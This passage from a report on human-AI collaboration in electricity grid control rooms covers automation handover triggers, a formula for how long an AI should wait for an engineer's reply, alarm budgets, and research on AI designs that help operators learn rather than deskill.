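Whether the operator changes the level of automation (adaptable automation) or the system does (adaptive automation), one side may be able to propose a change that the other can refuse. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from a US Navy programme on aircraft that could take over tasks from the pilot. In one of them, Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman distinguish "executive logic", in which the pilot has the final say, from "emergency logic", in which the system acts without asking. Between the two, the system can recommend a change and wait for consent, or make the change unless the pilot overrides it.

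The best rule may depend on the direction of the handover. If the AI takes over routine switching unnecessarily, the engineer can take it back, but if it hands switching to an engineer who is on the telephone, there may be nobody doing it. A handover to a person should therefore take effect only after that person accepts it, and until then the AI should keep the grid as safe as it can.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by what they change and what triggers the change. The table lists six possible triggers for a control room.

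| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Twelve alarms are waiting, so the AI takes over routine switching | Twelve easy alarms may be less work than one hard one |
| The operator's performance | The engineer has missed two overload warnings, so the AI starts to handle them | The system reacts only after performance has dropped |
| The AI's confidence | The AI's forecasts disagree, so it asks the engineer to decide | An AI can be confident and wrong |
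| An event | A second line fails, so the AI stops switching without consent | Somebody has to think of the event beforehand |
| A schedule | The engineer monitors the lines unaided from 10:00 to 10:10 | The time may turn out to be a bad one |
| Physiological signs | A controller's pupils widen, so the AI takes over some routine messages | The signs are hard to interpret |

Hilburn, Molloy and their co-authors thought event triggers were in some respects the easiest to build, but pointed out that they take no account of how busy the operator is. Measuring the operator avoids this problem if the measure is good enough. Parasuraman (2009) used a performance trigger. Software tracked how well each person noticed changes on a crowded display, and switched on an aid for recognising targets depending on the result.

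Physiological triggers may work worst when the operator most needs them. Hilburn studied a decision aid that switched on according to workload. In heavy traffic, people's pupils were about equally wide whether they always worked by hand or always had the automation, perhaps because pupil size had reached its maximum. If so, a trigger based on pupil size could not distinguish a busy controller from an overwhelmed one. Hilburn still concluded from the physiological data that shifting tasks during operation can keep mental workload manageable.

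*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload between an upper and a lower limit, since attention drifts when there is too little to do. A system that takes tasks away in busy periods should therefore give some back in quiet ones.

Two sensible triggers can also conflict. A storm brings more alarms, so a workload trigger moves decisions to the AI. It also produces grid conditions that the AI has rarely encountered, so a confidence trigger moves decisions to the engineer. The company has to decide in advance which trigger takes priority. For most storms, it could let the AI keep the routine overloads and pass on only the cases where its confidence is low. If the engineer can't handle that many cases, changing the level of automation won't help, and the control room needs another engineer or a more lightly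 loaded grid.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation in experiments

The most direct comparisons come from a simulated process plant. In one experiment, researchers trained 36 people for three hours and then tested them for four, partly in loud noise to create stress. The level of automation changed in response to events for some participants and in response to their own performance for others, while the rest changed it themselves. No arrangement clearly produced the best performance. But people who controlled the level themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident, while those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. That may be because each change was a sign that they were doing badly, although the experiment did not establish the reason.

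A second experiment on the same simulated plant, with 60 people, compared three ways of letting operators choose the level of automation. Some could change it whenever they liked, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forcing a choice worked slightly better than the other two. In a third experiment, most people picked a level that relieved them of most tasks but left them the decisions, and they rarely changed it. An adaptable system may therefore behave much like a fixed one unless something reminds operators that they can change the level.

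The navy programme tried to separate the effect of who controls the switching from the effect of the switching itself. Participants flew a simulated aircraft for four 20-minute sessions, and an autopilot could take over the steering for two minutes at a time. In two sessions, they decided when to use it. The computer then imposed each person's pattern of switches on someone else, with a warning before each change, so both conditions had the same switches at the same times. In preliminary results, performance fell slightly under both forms of control, but it fell less when people controlled the switching themselves.

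However, operators may be poor judges of when they need help. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also in Morrison's collection, let participants use automation when they wanted it. Early on, those who made the largest errors in managing fuel used it more often, but later, when participants were tired, those with the largest errors seldom used it. A dispatcher at the end of a night shift may likewise be least likely to switch on the AI when they need it most. Sinaiko's observation that busy people take work back from the computer raises a similar concern.

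These findings suggest a mixed arrangement, which at least one experiment has tested. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a hybrid system for controlling a simulated robotic arm. The system normally chose the level of automation, but operators could override it when they saw a need and had the time. In an experiment comparing this arrangement with fixed, purely adaptive and purely adaptable ones, the hybrid improved performance.

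Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* is a meta-analysis of experiments on adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust in it was healthier when events or their own state triggered the changes and the system made those changes visible. This differs somewhat from the process-plant result, in which performance-based triggers were stressful. People may accept help more readily for fatigue than for poor performance, though both describe the operator.

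In air traffic control, adaptive automation is still more of a plan than a tested practice. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, has a master plan with five levels of automation. According to Nylin and colleagues, SESAR does not expect air traffic management to fully reach the fifth level, with no human involvement, in the near future. Its plan instead points towards adaptive automation that can start most tasks but not complete all of them. Controllers would have to try such automation before anyone could say whether it works better than adaptable automation.

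A grid company should probably start with a system that suggests changes and an engineer who accepts or rejects them. The company can allow changes without consent in a few situations where there is no time to ask, but it should name these in advance. The evidence for this arrangement is mostly about confidence, effort and small differences in performance, so a company with good results from its own simulator should give those results more weight.

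### Returning a task for ten minutes

A short return to manual control can make people better at monitoring the automation afterwards. The navy programme first measured how poorly people monitored automation. People without pilot training steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation watched the engines, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. They detected over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves, but only about 32% when backing up the automation. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes. The detection rate of eight experienced pilots fell less, from about 70% to about 55%.

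Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning a task to manual control helps people notice automation failures. Participants did three tasks, including an automated engine task, in three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes of automation. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. A control group left it automated throughout. After the ten minutes of manual control, both of the other groups detected significantly more automation failures than before.

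Morrison's collection contains what appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, which gives the detection rates. The experiment had 18 participants, none of them pilots. All the groups detected about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the two groups that had done the task by hand detected about 62% on average. In the first ten minutes after automation resumed, they detected about 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the control group. Returning the task only to people chosen by their performance, with a cut-off at 57% of failures detected, worked about as well as returning it to everyone.

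The improvement faded over the following blocks. The navy researchers therefore tried two manual periods with a new group, and detection was again significantly better after them than before. They suggested that a company could use the level of monitoring it needed to decide how often to return a task to operators.

Jones (2007), in *Effect of Repeated Function Allocation and Reliability on Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, did not find this lasting benefit. Fifty-four students completed four 25-minute sessions, and half of them repeatedly took back the monitoring task for five minutes at a time. They detected more malfunctions while they had the task, but not after the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short to rebuild the habit of checking. The automation's reliability, which was 30%, 60% or 90%, may also have affected the result.

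A grid company could try the ten-minute manual period for spotting overloads. While the engineer watches the lines unaided, the AI can keep monitoring in the background and raise an alarm if the engineer has missed an overload and the deadline for deciding is close. Ten manual minutes after every 40 automated ones would take up a fifth of the shift, or 96 minutes in eight hours, so the company should first check that engineers do catch more of the AI's errors afterwards. That will be hard to measure if the AI rarely makes errors. The experiments had enough malfunctions to calculate a detection rate within ten minutes, but a good AI might miss one overload a month, and nobody has shown that a manual period helps people notice events that rare.

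This differs from scheduled manual practice, which is meant to preserve the skill of finding remedies and needs longer, more varied exercises.

### How long the AI should wait for an answer

Suppose the AI has found a remedy for line 7, but the engineer would probably choose a better one. The AI can ask the engineer, but if no answer comes, it eventually has to act alone. A company might set the same round number, such as five minutes, as the wait for every decision.

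*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, software assistants that helped a research group in California arrange its meetings. The first version waited indefinitely for its user's reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the limit ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

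They replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. The value of asking somebody depends on how good that person's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and how much the delay costs. A simplified version, which can be worked out by hand, uses three quantities:

- The operator replies at a constant rate of *r* per minute. If *r* is 0.5, a reply takes two minutes on average.
- The operator's decision is worth *D* more than the AI's.
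- Waiting *t* minutes costs *ct*²/2, so each extra minute costs more than the one before. After *t* minutes, the cost is rising at a rate of *ct* per minute.

Now imagine that the AI has waited *t* minutes and is about to either act or wait a moment longer. Call the length of that moment *h*. The chance that the operator replies within it is *rh*, and a reply is worth *D*, so the expected gain from waiting is *rDh*. The extra cost is *cth*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rD* is greater than *ct*. The left side never changes, while the right side grows steadily, so the two become equal once, at

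*T* = *rD*/*c*.

With *r* = 0.5, *D* = 20 and *c* = 2, the expected gain is always 10 per minute. The cost is rising by 6 per minute after three minutes, so the AI should keep waiting, and by 12 after six minutes, so the AI has waited too long. The best deadline is five minutes, when the cost is rising by 10 per minute and matches the gain. *D* and the cost of waiting must be in the same unit, such as thousands of euros.

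The same answer follows from the expected value of the whole arrangement, compared with acting at once:

*V*(*T*) = *D*(1 − e^(−*rT*)) − (*c*/*r*²)[1 − (1 + *rT*)e^(−*rT*)].

The first term is the benefit of the operator's better decision multiplied by the chance of receiving it in time, and the second is the expected cost of waiting. The slope of *V* is e^(−*rT*)(*rD* − *cT*), so *V* rises until *T* = *rD*/*c* and then falls. In the example, *V* is 12.7 for a deadline of five minutes, 10.5 for two minutes and 12.0 if the AI waits forever. The exact deadline makes little difference when the operator replies this quickly.

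The choice of deadline matters a great deal when the operator is busy. If a reply takes ten minutes on average, *r* is 0.1 and the best deadline is one minute. Keeping the five-minute limit would give a value of −10.2, which is worse than never asking, and waiting indefinitely would give −180. The main benefit of a deadline is protecting the grid when nobody answers. The table shows how the best deadline changes with the operator's situation.

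| Engineer | *r* | *D* | Best deadline | Decisions the engineer makes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised and free | 0.5 | 20 | 5 minutes | 92% |
| Practised but busy | 0.1 | 20 | 1 minute | 10% |
| Less skilled, equally fast | 0.5 | 8 | 2 minutes | 63% |
| Less skilled and slower | 0.25 | 8 | 1 minute | 22% |

The last two rows show how the formula can speed up deskilling, as can repeatedly giving each task to whichever side does it better. When engineers lose skill, *D* shrinks, so the AI gives them less time and they get less practice. The formula does not count what engineers learn by making decisions. A company that recalculates *D* every year should therefore treat a large drop as a reason for training as well as for a shorter deadline. If *D* falls below zero, the engineers' decisions are worse than the AI's, and asking them only wastes time.

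The assumption of a constant reply rate can also easily be wrong. It implies that an answer is as likely in the first ten seconds as in the fourth minute, but an engineer has to read and simulate a proposal first. If that takes exactly six minutes, an AI with a five-minute deadline always acts a minute before the answer arrives. Extending the deadline to six minutes doesn't help, because the penalty for waiting would then be 36 and the better decision is worth only 20. The AI has to ask earlier, while the penalty for a delay is still small.

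The harm from waiting may not grow smoothly either. If line 7 will trip in six minutes and the AI's own remedy takes two, the AI must act within four, whatever the formula gives. If every minute of waiting does the same harm, there is no best deadline to calculate. The AI compares *rD* with the harm per minute, and should either wait until the operator replies or not ask. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this result: when the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an AI that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person.

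A company can also let the AI give people more time to decide. In the meeting example, an assistant could postpone the meeting while it waits for its user to answer. On a grid, the AI could cut a wind farm's output slightly so that line 7 heats up more slowly while the engineer decides. In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues plotted, adding time was most useful when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high, because extra time isn't needed when someone is about to answer and is unlikely to help when they probably won't. The 50 short postponements also suggest that the AI should plan ahead, since one large cut in output may cost less than a series of small ones.

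### Warnings on a limited budget

The deadline model assumes that the AI can detect when it needs the operator's help. In 2021, the French grid company RTE tested this ability in a competition called "Learning to run a power network with trust". AI agents operated a simulated grid autonomously, but had to raise an alarm in advance when they had little confidence in their actions, and indicate which part of the grid was at risk. Each alarm used up part of a budget that represented the operator's limited attention, so an agent that raised one at every doubt would have no budget left for a serious problem.

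An AI with a limited budget of alarms has to rank its doubts. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to look into each alarm and has 15 minutes an hour to do so, which gives a budget of three alarms an hour. If the AI has used two by 18:20 and a storm will arrive at 18:40, it should save the third unless the present danger is greater than the one it expects later. The company could also reserve one alarm for emergencies, because the AI must always be able to warn of an imminent blackout, even after it has used up its budget.

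The competition is now mainly of historical interest. It used a budget of points in place of a human operator, so it tested whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether people would respond well to the warnings. In a later edition, in 2023, agents had to give more specific warnings by flagging individual lines whose sudden loss they did not expect to be able to handle. These warnings are easier to act on because grid engineers already plan for the loss of single lines and can prepare a remedy before anything fails.

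### When handovers go wrong

A handover can come too late even if the operator is free. To take over, a person has to understand the situation and what the automation has been doing about it. Nylin and colleagues point out that this may take longer than doing the whole job without automation. They suggest that the AI keep control of the task and consult the person earlier, as a colleague would.

Their example involves two aircraft on crossing routes, which must stay five nautical miles apart. The automation's best solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would take it closer to the neighbouring sector than the usual 2.5 miles. The neighbouring controller would probably agree, but the automation has no authority to ask. A left turn would avoid this problem but lengthen the flight. The automation presents this choice to its own controller, early enough to get an answer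 before it is too late for the aircraft to turn. It also monitors how busy the controller is and times the question accordingly. The timing can vary, but the controller always receives the same kind of information, so that it is predictable.

Nylin and colleagues worked this out with a scripted scenario in a simulator, because such automation doesn't exist yet. For grids, the design still suggests that an AI that can relieve line 7 only with the neighbouring grid company's agreement should raise the matter while redispatch is still possible, and keep redispatch ready in case nobody answers.

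Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the AI is working at one level but it is working at another. Suppose the AI is normally allowed to switch lines at substation 5 by itself, but a second line failure has put it into management by consent. An engineer who was on the telephone when this happened may see a proposal on the screen and assume that the AI is already carrying it out. The engineer and the AI then both wait while the line heats up. Adaptive systems are more prone to this because the operator does not make the change. Adaptable systems have the same weakness at shift handover, when the person who chose the level leaves.

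Marot and colleagues want a grid assistant to make clear who is in charge. The company can support this by using only two or three levels of autonomy, displaying the current level next to each proposal and requiring the engineer to acknowledge any change the system makes to it. The display may also make it easier to return to manual control. In the navy programme, such returns were less disruptive when people could act directly on the objects shown on the screen than when they had to use a more complex interface.

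Rapid back-and-forth handovers are mostly a fault in the handover rule. Suppose the AI takes over routine switching when six alarms are waiting and returns it when there are fewer than six. If the number goes 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6 over five minutes, control changes hands five times. If the AI instead returns the task only when three or fewer alarms are left, control changes hands once. Control engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

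Separate thresholds are not enough to prevent frequent switching if the number of alarms swings widely, for instance from six to three and back every two minutes. A minimum time in each mode limits how often control can change. The navy experiments are a rough guide to how long it should be. When 24 people changed between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks, the researchers found no loss of performance on the return to manual control. In the experiment with two-minute periods of automation, people switched between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse with more switches. Ten minutes is therefore a reasonable first setting for a control room to test, though both experiments used simple flying tasks.

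The minimum time should limit only the system. An engineer who sees the AI making a mistake must be able to take control at once, and the AI should not take it back a minute later because six alarms are waiting. The company may also want exceptions for named emergencies, such as the loss of a second line. If engineers often override the AI during the minimum time, the thresholds are probably wrong.

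Handover at peak workload is harder to prevent, because the conditions the AI can't handle often also keep the engineer busy. At 18:30 in a storm, the AI may be unable to resolve four overloads while the engineer already has nine alarms waiting. Handing over all four at once would follow the rule that people decide difficult cases, but the engineer could not deal with them in time. The AI should hand over only the overload with the nearest deadline that the engineer can still meet, and list the remedies it has rejected and why.

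For the other three, the company needs a cautious measure that the AI may take when nobody can accept the handover, such as cutting wind output by an amount the engineer approved that afternoon. This will cost more than a good switching action. The traffic limits that NATS imposed in 2023 were a similar measure. The AI can also spread the work among colleagues by sending a case to an engineer who has time for it and knows that part of the grid.

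## Designing the AI so that operators learn from it

When engineers' decisions get worse, there is less reason for the AI to wait for them. A company can shorten the wait, or it can design the AI so that engineers get better at their job by working with it. Most decision-support tools aren't designed to teach their users and only present a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation.

### Why correct recommendations teach little

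Suppose the AI recommends a new arrangement at substation 5, the engineer approves it, and the overload on line 7 disappears. The advice was good, but the engineer did not have to work out why the line was overloaded or whether a change at another substation would have worked as well. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, compare such an AI to a teacher who simply tells students the answers to complex maths problems.

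Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured how much people learn from different kinds of advice. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutritional fact came up once before any help, once with help from a simulated AI, and once afterwards without help. The researchers scored improvement as a share of the maximum possible, so someone who went from 60% right to 70% would score 0.25, a quarter of the remaining 40 points. For comparison, participants also answered questions on other facts without AI help, learning only whether they were right.

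| What the AI gave | Gain with its help | Later gain without help | Later gain on facts with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, but only after the person had decided | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation alone | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation by itself led to significantly more learning than no AI help, and it did so again in a second sample. People who read that avocados are a significant source of fat still had to work out which meal this favoured. Contrary to what the researchers expected, making people decide first did not significantly increase learning. The researchers suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining it with what they already knew.

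For a grid engineer, an explanation alone might read, "Line 9 is out for maintenance, so more power than usual is passing through substation 8 to line 7." The engineer would still have to find the switching action.

The AI in the experiments was always right, and participants were tested only minutes later. They had no special expertise and nothing depended on their answers, so experienced engineers might study an explanation more closely. The version without a recommendation also drew more attention to the explanation on the screen, which may account for some of its advantage.

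*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a later experiment with logic puzzles, supports the same conclusion. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. Their skill was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how often they asked. Weaker solvers may ask for more help, so the result does not prove that asking harmed them.

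### The Supportive AI Framework

AI4REALNET has developed a framework for AI that supports operators' thinking in ways other than recommending an answer. The table illustrates the four modes of this Supportive AI Framework with examples adapted from Hamouche and colleagues.

| Mode | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Provides information or an explanation | Marks the places where a bottleneck is forming |
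| Exploration | Lets the operator try things out | Simulates two remedies that the operator wants to compare |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to think | Asks which measurements made the operator expect an overload |
| Mirroring | Shows operators their own habits | Shows that an operator's forecasts are usually too optimistic |

Hamouche and colleagues turn these modes into a design method by combining them with two older theories. Mica Endsley's theory divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing the relevant signs, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. Adding decision-making gives four abilities an operator can improve. David Kolb's theory describes learning as a cycle in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general idea and then try the idea out. For each of the four abilities, the designer asks how the AI could help at each phase of this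 cycle.

With this method, designers have to ask what an engineer needs to learn. If an engineer picks a poor remedy because they overlooked that line 9 was out of service, a replay that highlights missed signals would help. If they saw the outage but didn't realise that line 9's power would move to line 7, a map of how the lines affect one another would help. If they understood both but expected the wind to drop, they would benefit from a comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

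### One incident through the learning cycle

Koster watched an operator at TenneT deal with an overload that the forecast had missed. When the load on one connection rose to 110% of its limit, the operator held off intervening and looked for nearby equipment that could provide relief, then checked the forecast, which showed no congestion. At 120%, alarms went off. The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieved the overload enough.

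Nobody used a learning design in that incident. With one, it might have gone as follows (the details below are invented).

**Predict.** While the operator is waiting with the load at 110%, the AI prompts them to estimate the load in half an hour and give the main reason. The operator enters 105% and gives the reason that clouds are moving in and will reduce solar output. The AI shows its own forecast only after the operator has answered.

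After the overload, the AI compares the operator's estimate of 105% with the actual 120% and asks which signs the operator based it on. The operator had checked the weather but not the maintenance schedule. A parallel line had gone out of service that morning, and the clouds arrived late.

The operator writes a rule, such as "If the parallel line is out and the solar parks produce more than 200 megawatts, this connection will overload."

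**The operator tests the rule in simulation.** The AI finds 20 past days with enough sun and simulates each one with the parallel line out. The connection overloads on 14 of them. On the other six, a large battery nearby was charging and absorbed some of the power. The operator adds "unless the battery is charging" and tests the new rule on different days, because it was adjusted to fit the first 20.

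The next sunny day with a line out gives the operator a chance to use the rule, and the cycle starts again.

Hamouche and colleagues list one function in which the AI drafts the if-then-unless rule itself from similar successful cases. This would save time, but it gives the operator another finished answer. They also list a function that fits the evidence on learning better, in which the AI encourages operators to formulate rules from patterns they have observed. Either way, somebody has to check the AI's account of the cause against measurements, or the operator may learn a mistake.

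Hamouche and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual. It lists functions an AI could have but does not test them with operators. Endsley's and Kolb's theories give reasons to expect the functions to work, but AI4REALNET has yet to show in its planned evaluation studies that they do.

### How GridOptions finds switching strategies

TenneT's GridOptions already gives operators more than a single recommendation, although it was not designed as a teaching tool. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks were multiplying. Lines in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two electrically and changes the paths power can take. A strategy specifies the arrangement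 of all nine substations for each period of the next day.

The program works in five steps:

1. It calculates the load on every line for every permitted arrangement and period, with all equipment working and after each single failure. It uses simplified equations, which make this exhaustive search feasible, and excludes arrangements in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits for many consecutive periods, while making sure that each period has several to choose from.
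3. It links these arrangements into strategies for the whole day. Each link has a cost that depends on the loads and the amount of switching, and the program finds the cheapest route through the day. It repeats this with many random weightings of its objectives, so one run may favour low loads and another may favour little switching.
4. It groups strategies that alter the same substations. From each group it picks the best on each objective and the best on average, along with some that need few changes during the day. This usually leaves 20 to 30 strategies.
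5. It recalculates the loads for these strategies with the full equations, in the simulation software that TenneT already uses for operations.

The program has five objectives: to keep loads low when everything works, to keep them low after one failure, to change the arrangement at few points in the day, to open few couplers, and to make each change small. These objectives conflict. For example, one strategy might lower the highest load from 118% to 92% with four changes during the day, while another might lower it to 99% with one change. An operator who distrusts the forecast would probably choose the first, while one who expects a busy day might choose the second.

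GridOptions therefore shows the evidence for and against each strategy and leaves the choice to the operator. The screen compares strategies period by period, with warning colours where loads are too high. The comparison includes the default of leaving all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is safe. The developers regard this as a form of "evaluative AI", an approach Miller proposed in 2023. They argue that people who can only accept or reject one recommendation tend to trust it too much or too little, and that choosing among several options makes better use of their expertise.

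Relatively simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%, according to Viebahn and colleagues. But producing a new set of strategies every day proved impractical because the calculation took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. TenneT's first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the developers could update about once a month after going through new strategies with the operators.

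A fixed list of strategies may help operators learn, because they see the same ones succeed and fail under different conditions. But they could also learn the list and still not know much about how to find other remedies. In the first version of GridOptions, operators could not test their own ideas on the screen, although the developers named this as a possible extension. In terms of the Supportive AI Framework, the tool offered transparency and limited exploration, but it neither prompted operators to reflect nor showed them their own habits.

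### The 2025 evaluation of GridOptions

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each had an individual session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI, and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. No operator failed a task, and four completed every task without help. Two asked a question only at the end, about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often.

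Three of the eight operators then returned for a second session. The researchers chose two who had done very well and one who had done less well, to check whether familiarity with the tool affected the results. The operators carried out broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and their workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
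|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in and acceptance of AI | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99 | 3 |

The study shows that these operators could use the tool and found it easy. Including every user is a strength, but three people are too few for the usability and workload scores to mean much. Some of the evaluators had also developed the tool. The researchers acknowledge that results might differ under stressful conditions, and that they did not test what happens when the AI's solutions are worse.

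The evaluation did not measure learning. Some operators skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to operate, but they may have known this before they had the tool. Low workload is not evidence of learning either, since people tend to learn more when they have to make an effort.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines what a study of learning would have to measure as the difference between the decisions people make without help after a period of using an AI and those they would have made if they had never used it. Without a comparison group, like the South control room in the earlier example, an apparent gain can hide a loss. If operators went from solving 75% of test cases to 78% after a year with GridOptions, but similar operators without it went from 75% to 83%, the tool lowered their score by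 five percentage points. TenneT had no comparison group because all eight senior operators already had the tool.

Publications since then, including the one that set out the three collaboration patterns for TenneT, have focused on design. In October 2025 Koster still described GridOptions as at an early stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues had already recommended introducing such tools gradually so that operators have time to learn. None of this work measured whether operators learn.

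### Withholding, timing and contrasting advice

Several experiments outside control rooms have tested changes to how an AI gives advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The 199 participants had to find which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrates and replace it. When the AI was wrong, they picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with these designs and 8% when the advice appeared at once. Without any AI, they picked the right ingredient 49% of the time.

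This experiment measured reliance on the AI, not learning. Gajos and Mamykina later found that people learned no more when they decided before seeing the AI's advice, though their participants may have had little knowledge to practise. An engineer who looks for a remedy before seeing the AI's is at least using the skill, which might help to preserve it, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

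The AI can also explain its choice by contrasting it with the one a person would probably make. In Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. A second model predicted what a typical person would choose, and the explanation covered only the differences between that choice and the AI's. People who received these explanations improved their unaided decisions significantly more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were just as accurate. An AI advising grid operators might write: "You may be considering substation 5. It relieves line 7, but if line 4 fails, line 6 will overload. Substation 8 avoids this."

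The prediction of the person's choice has to be reasonably good. Explanations that used a random alternative seemed to teach less, although the difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own choice first, then contrasting it with the AI's, taught about as much as predicting it, but people felt less competent and less in control. All these results are short-term.

An AI could also vary its help from case to case. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used records of 142 people to train policies that chose among no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request. They trained one policy to improve the accuracy of immediate decisions and another to improve learning. Participants answered six questions alone, then 21 with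 the AI, then six more alone.

The accuracy policy worked in both experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants. The learning policy was much less successful. In the first experiment, only people who did not especially enjoy demanding thinking learned more with it than with the accuracy policy. In the second, no group learned significantly more, and people made less accurate decisions while using it. The researchers blame this partly on a weak training signal and partly on a lack of forms of help that reliably teach. These results give a company reason to be sceptical of a supplier who promises software that can determine when to teach each engineer.

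Simpler designs have had larger effects among students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and no detectably worse in the exam. As the paper points out, the second tutor used the same model with different instructions, so anyone who deploys an AI could make the change.

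In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left complete answers available and showed people how they were using them, an approach close to mirroring. In an experiment with 704 people who practised fractions, some received messages between exercises about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill. The messages roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their performance in a test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). For someone with a 60% chance of a correct answer, that improvement would raise the chance to about 69%.

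Maier and colleagues also tried a reward. A correct answer earned ten points if people had used no help or only general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the whole solution. They found no evidence that the reward changed anything. A control room could easily send an engineer similar messages, such as "You looked at the AI's remedy first in 19 of your last 20 overloads." But solving fraction problems is very different from operating a grid, and nobody knows whether such messages still work after someone has seen fifty of them.

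### Proximal State Nudging

The experiments above changed what the AI tells people, whereas Proximal State Nudging changes which situations they practise. Srivastava and colleagues tested this method in driving simulators. For each situation, it estimates how well the learner would do with and without help. If the two estimates are similar, the situation is too easy or too hard to teach much. A large gap means the learner cannot yet manage alone but is close enough to learn.

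The software generates several possible continuations from the car's current position and scores each one. In the racing experiment, half the score came from how much the learner could gain and half from how well the car would do. With both rated from 0 to 1, a continuation with 0.8 for learning and 0.6 for driving would score 0.7 and beat one with 0.2 and 0.9, which would score 0.55. The method also reduces the machine's share of the steering where there is most to learn. If that share is normally 80% and the learning value is 0.75, it falls by three quarters, to 20%.

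Srivastava and colleagues compared three groups of ten people in a racing task and three more groups in a parallel parking task. In each task, one group practised with the new method, one with ordinary blended steering, and one alone. Everyone drove without help before and after the practice.

In racing, the new method improved unaided lap times about five times as much as ordinary blending did. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but drove less smoothly and had more than twice as many collisions while practising. In parking, the sevenfold advantage over blending appeared when people started from an angle they had not practised. A ratio like this can be large simply because ordinary blending taught very little. The groups were small, and the experiment took only about an hour, so the results don't show whether the skill lasts.

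The driving software's way of choosing cases could also work for grid engineers. Suppose engineers solve 95% of simple overloads alone and 98% with the AI, 50% and 90% of overloads that involve two substations, and 5% and 10% of the hardest overloads. The AI should save its teaching for the two-substation cases, where its help makes the most difference. Unlike the driving software, it must not push a live grid into a more instructive state. It can choose which of the day's overloads to present with a hint instead of an answer, or select cases for simulator training.

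### What teaching costs

Teaching may take less time than managers fear. In the earlier example of a control room with 300 overloads a year and 12 engineers, each engineer deals with about 25. Making a two-minute prediction in every case would take each engineer about 50 minutes a year.

But overloads come in bunches. On a stormy evening with 12 overloads an hour, predictions would take 24 minutes of the engineers' time each hour, when they already can't keep up. Even a single overload can leave too little time for a prediction. In the earlier redispatch example, the six-minute review ended exactly at the deadline for the decision, so a two-minute prediction beforehand would make the decision two minutes late.

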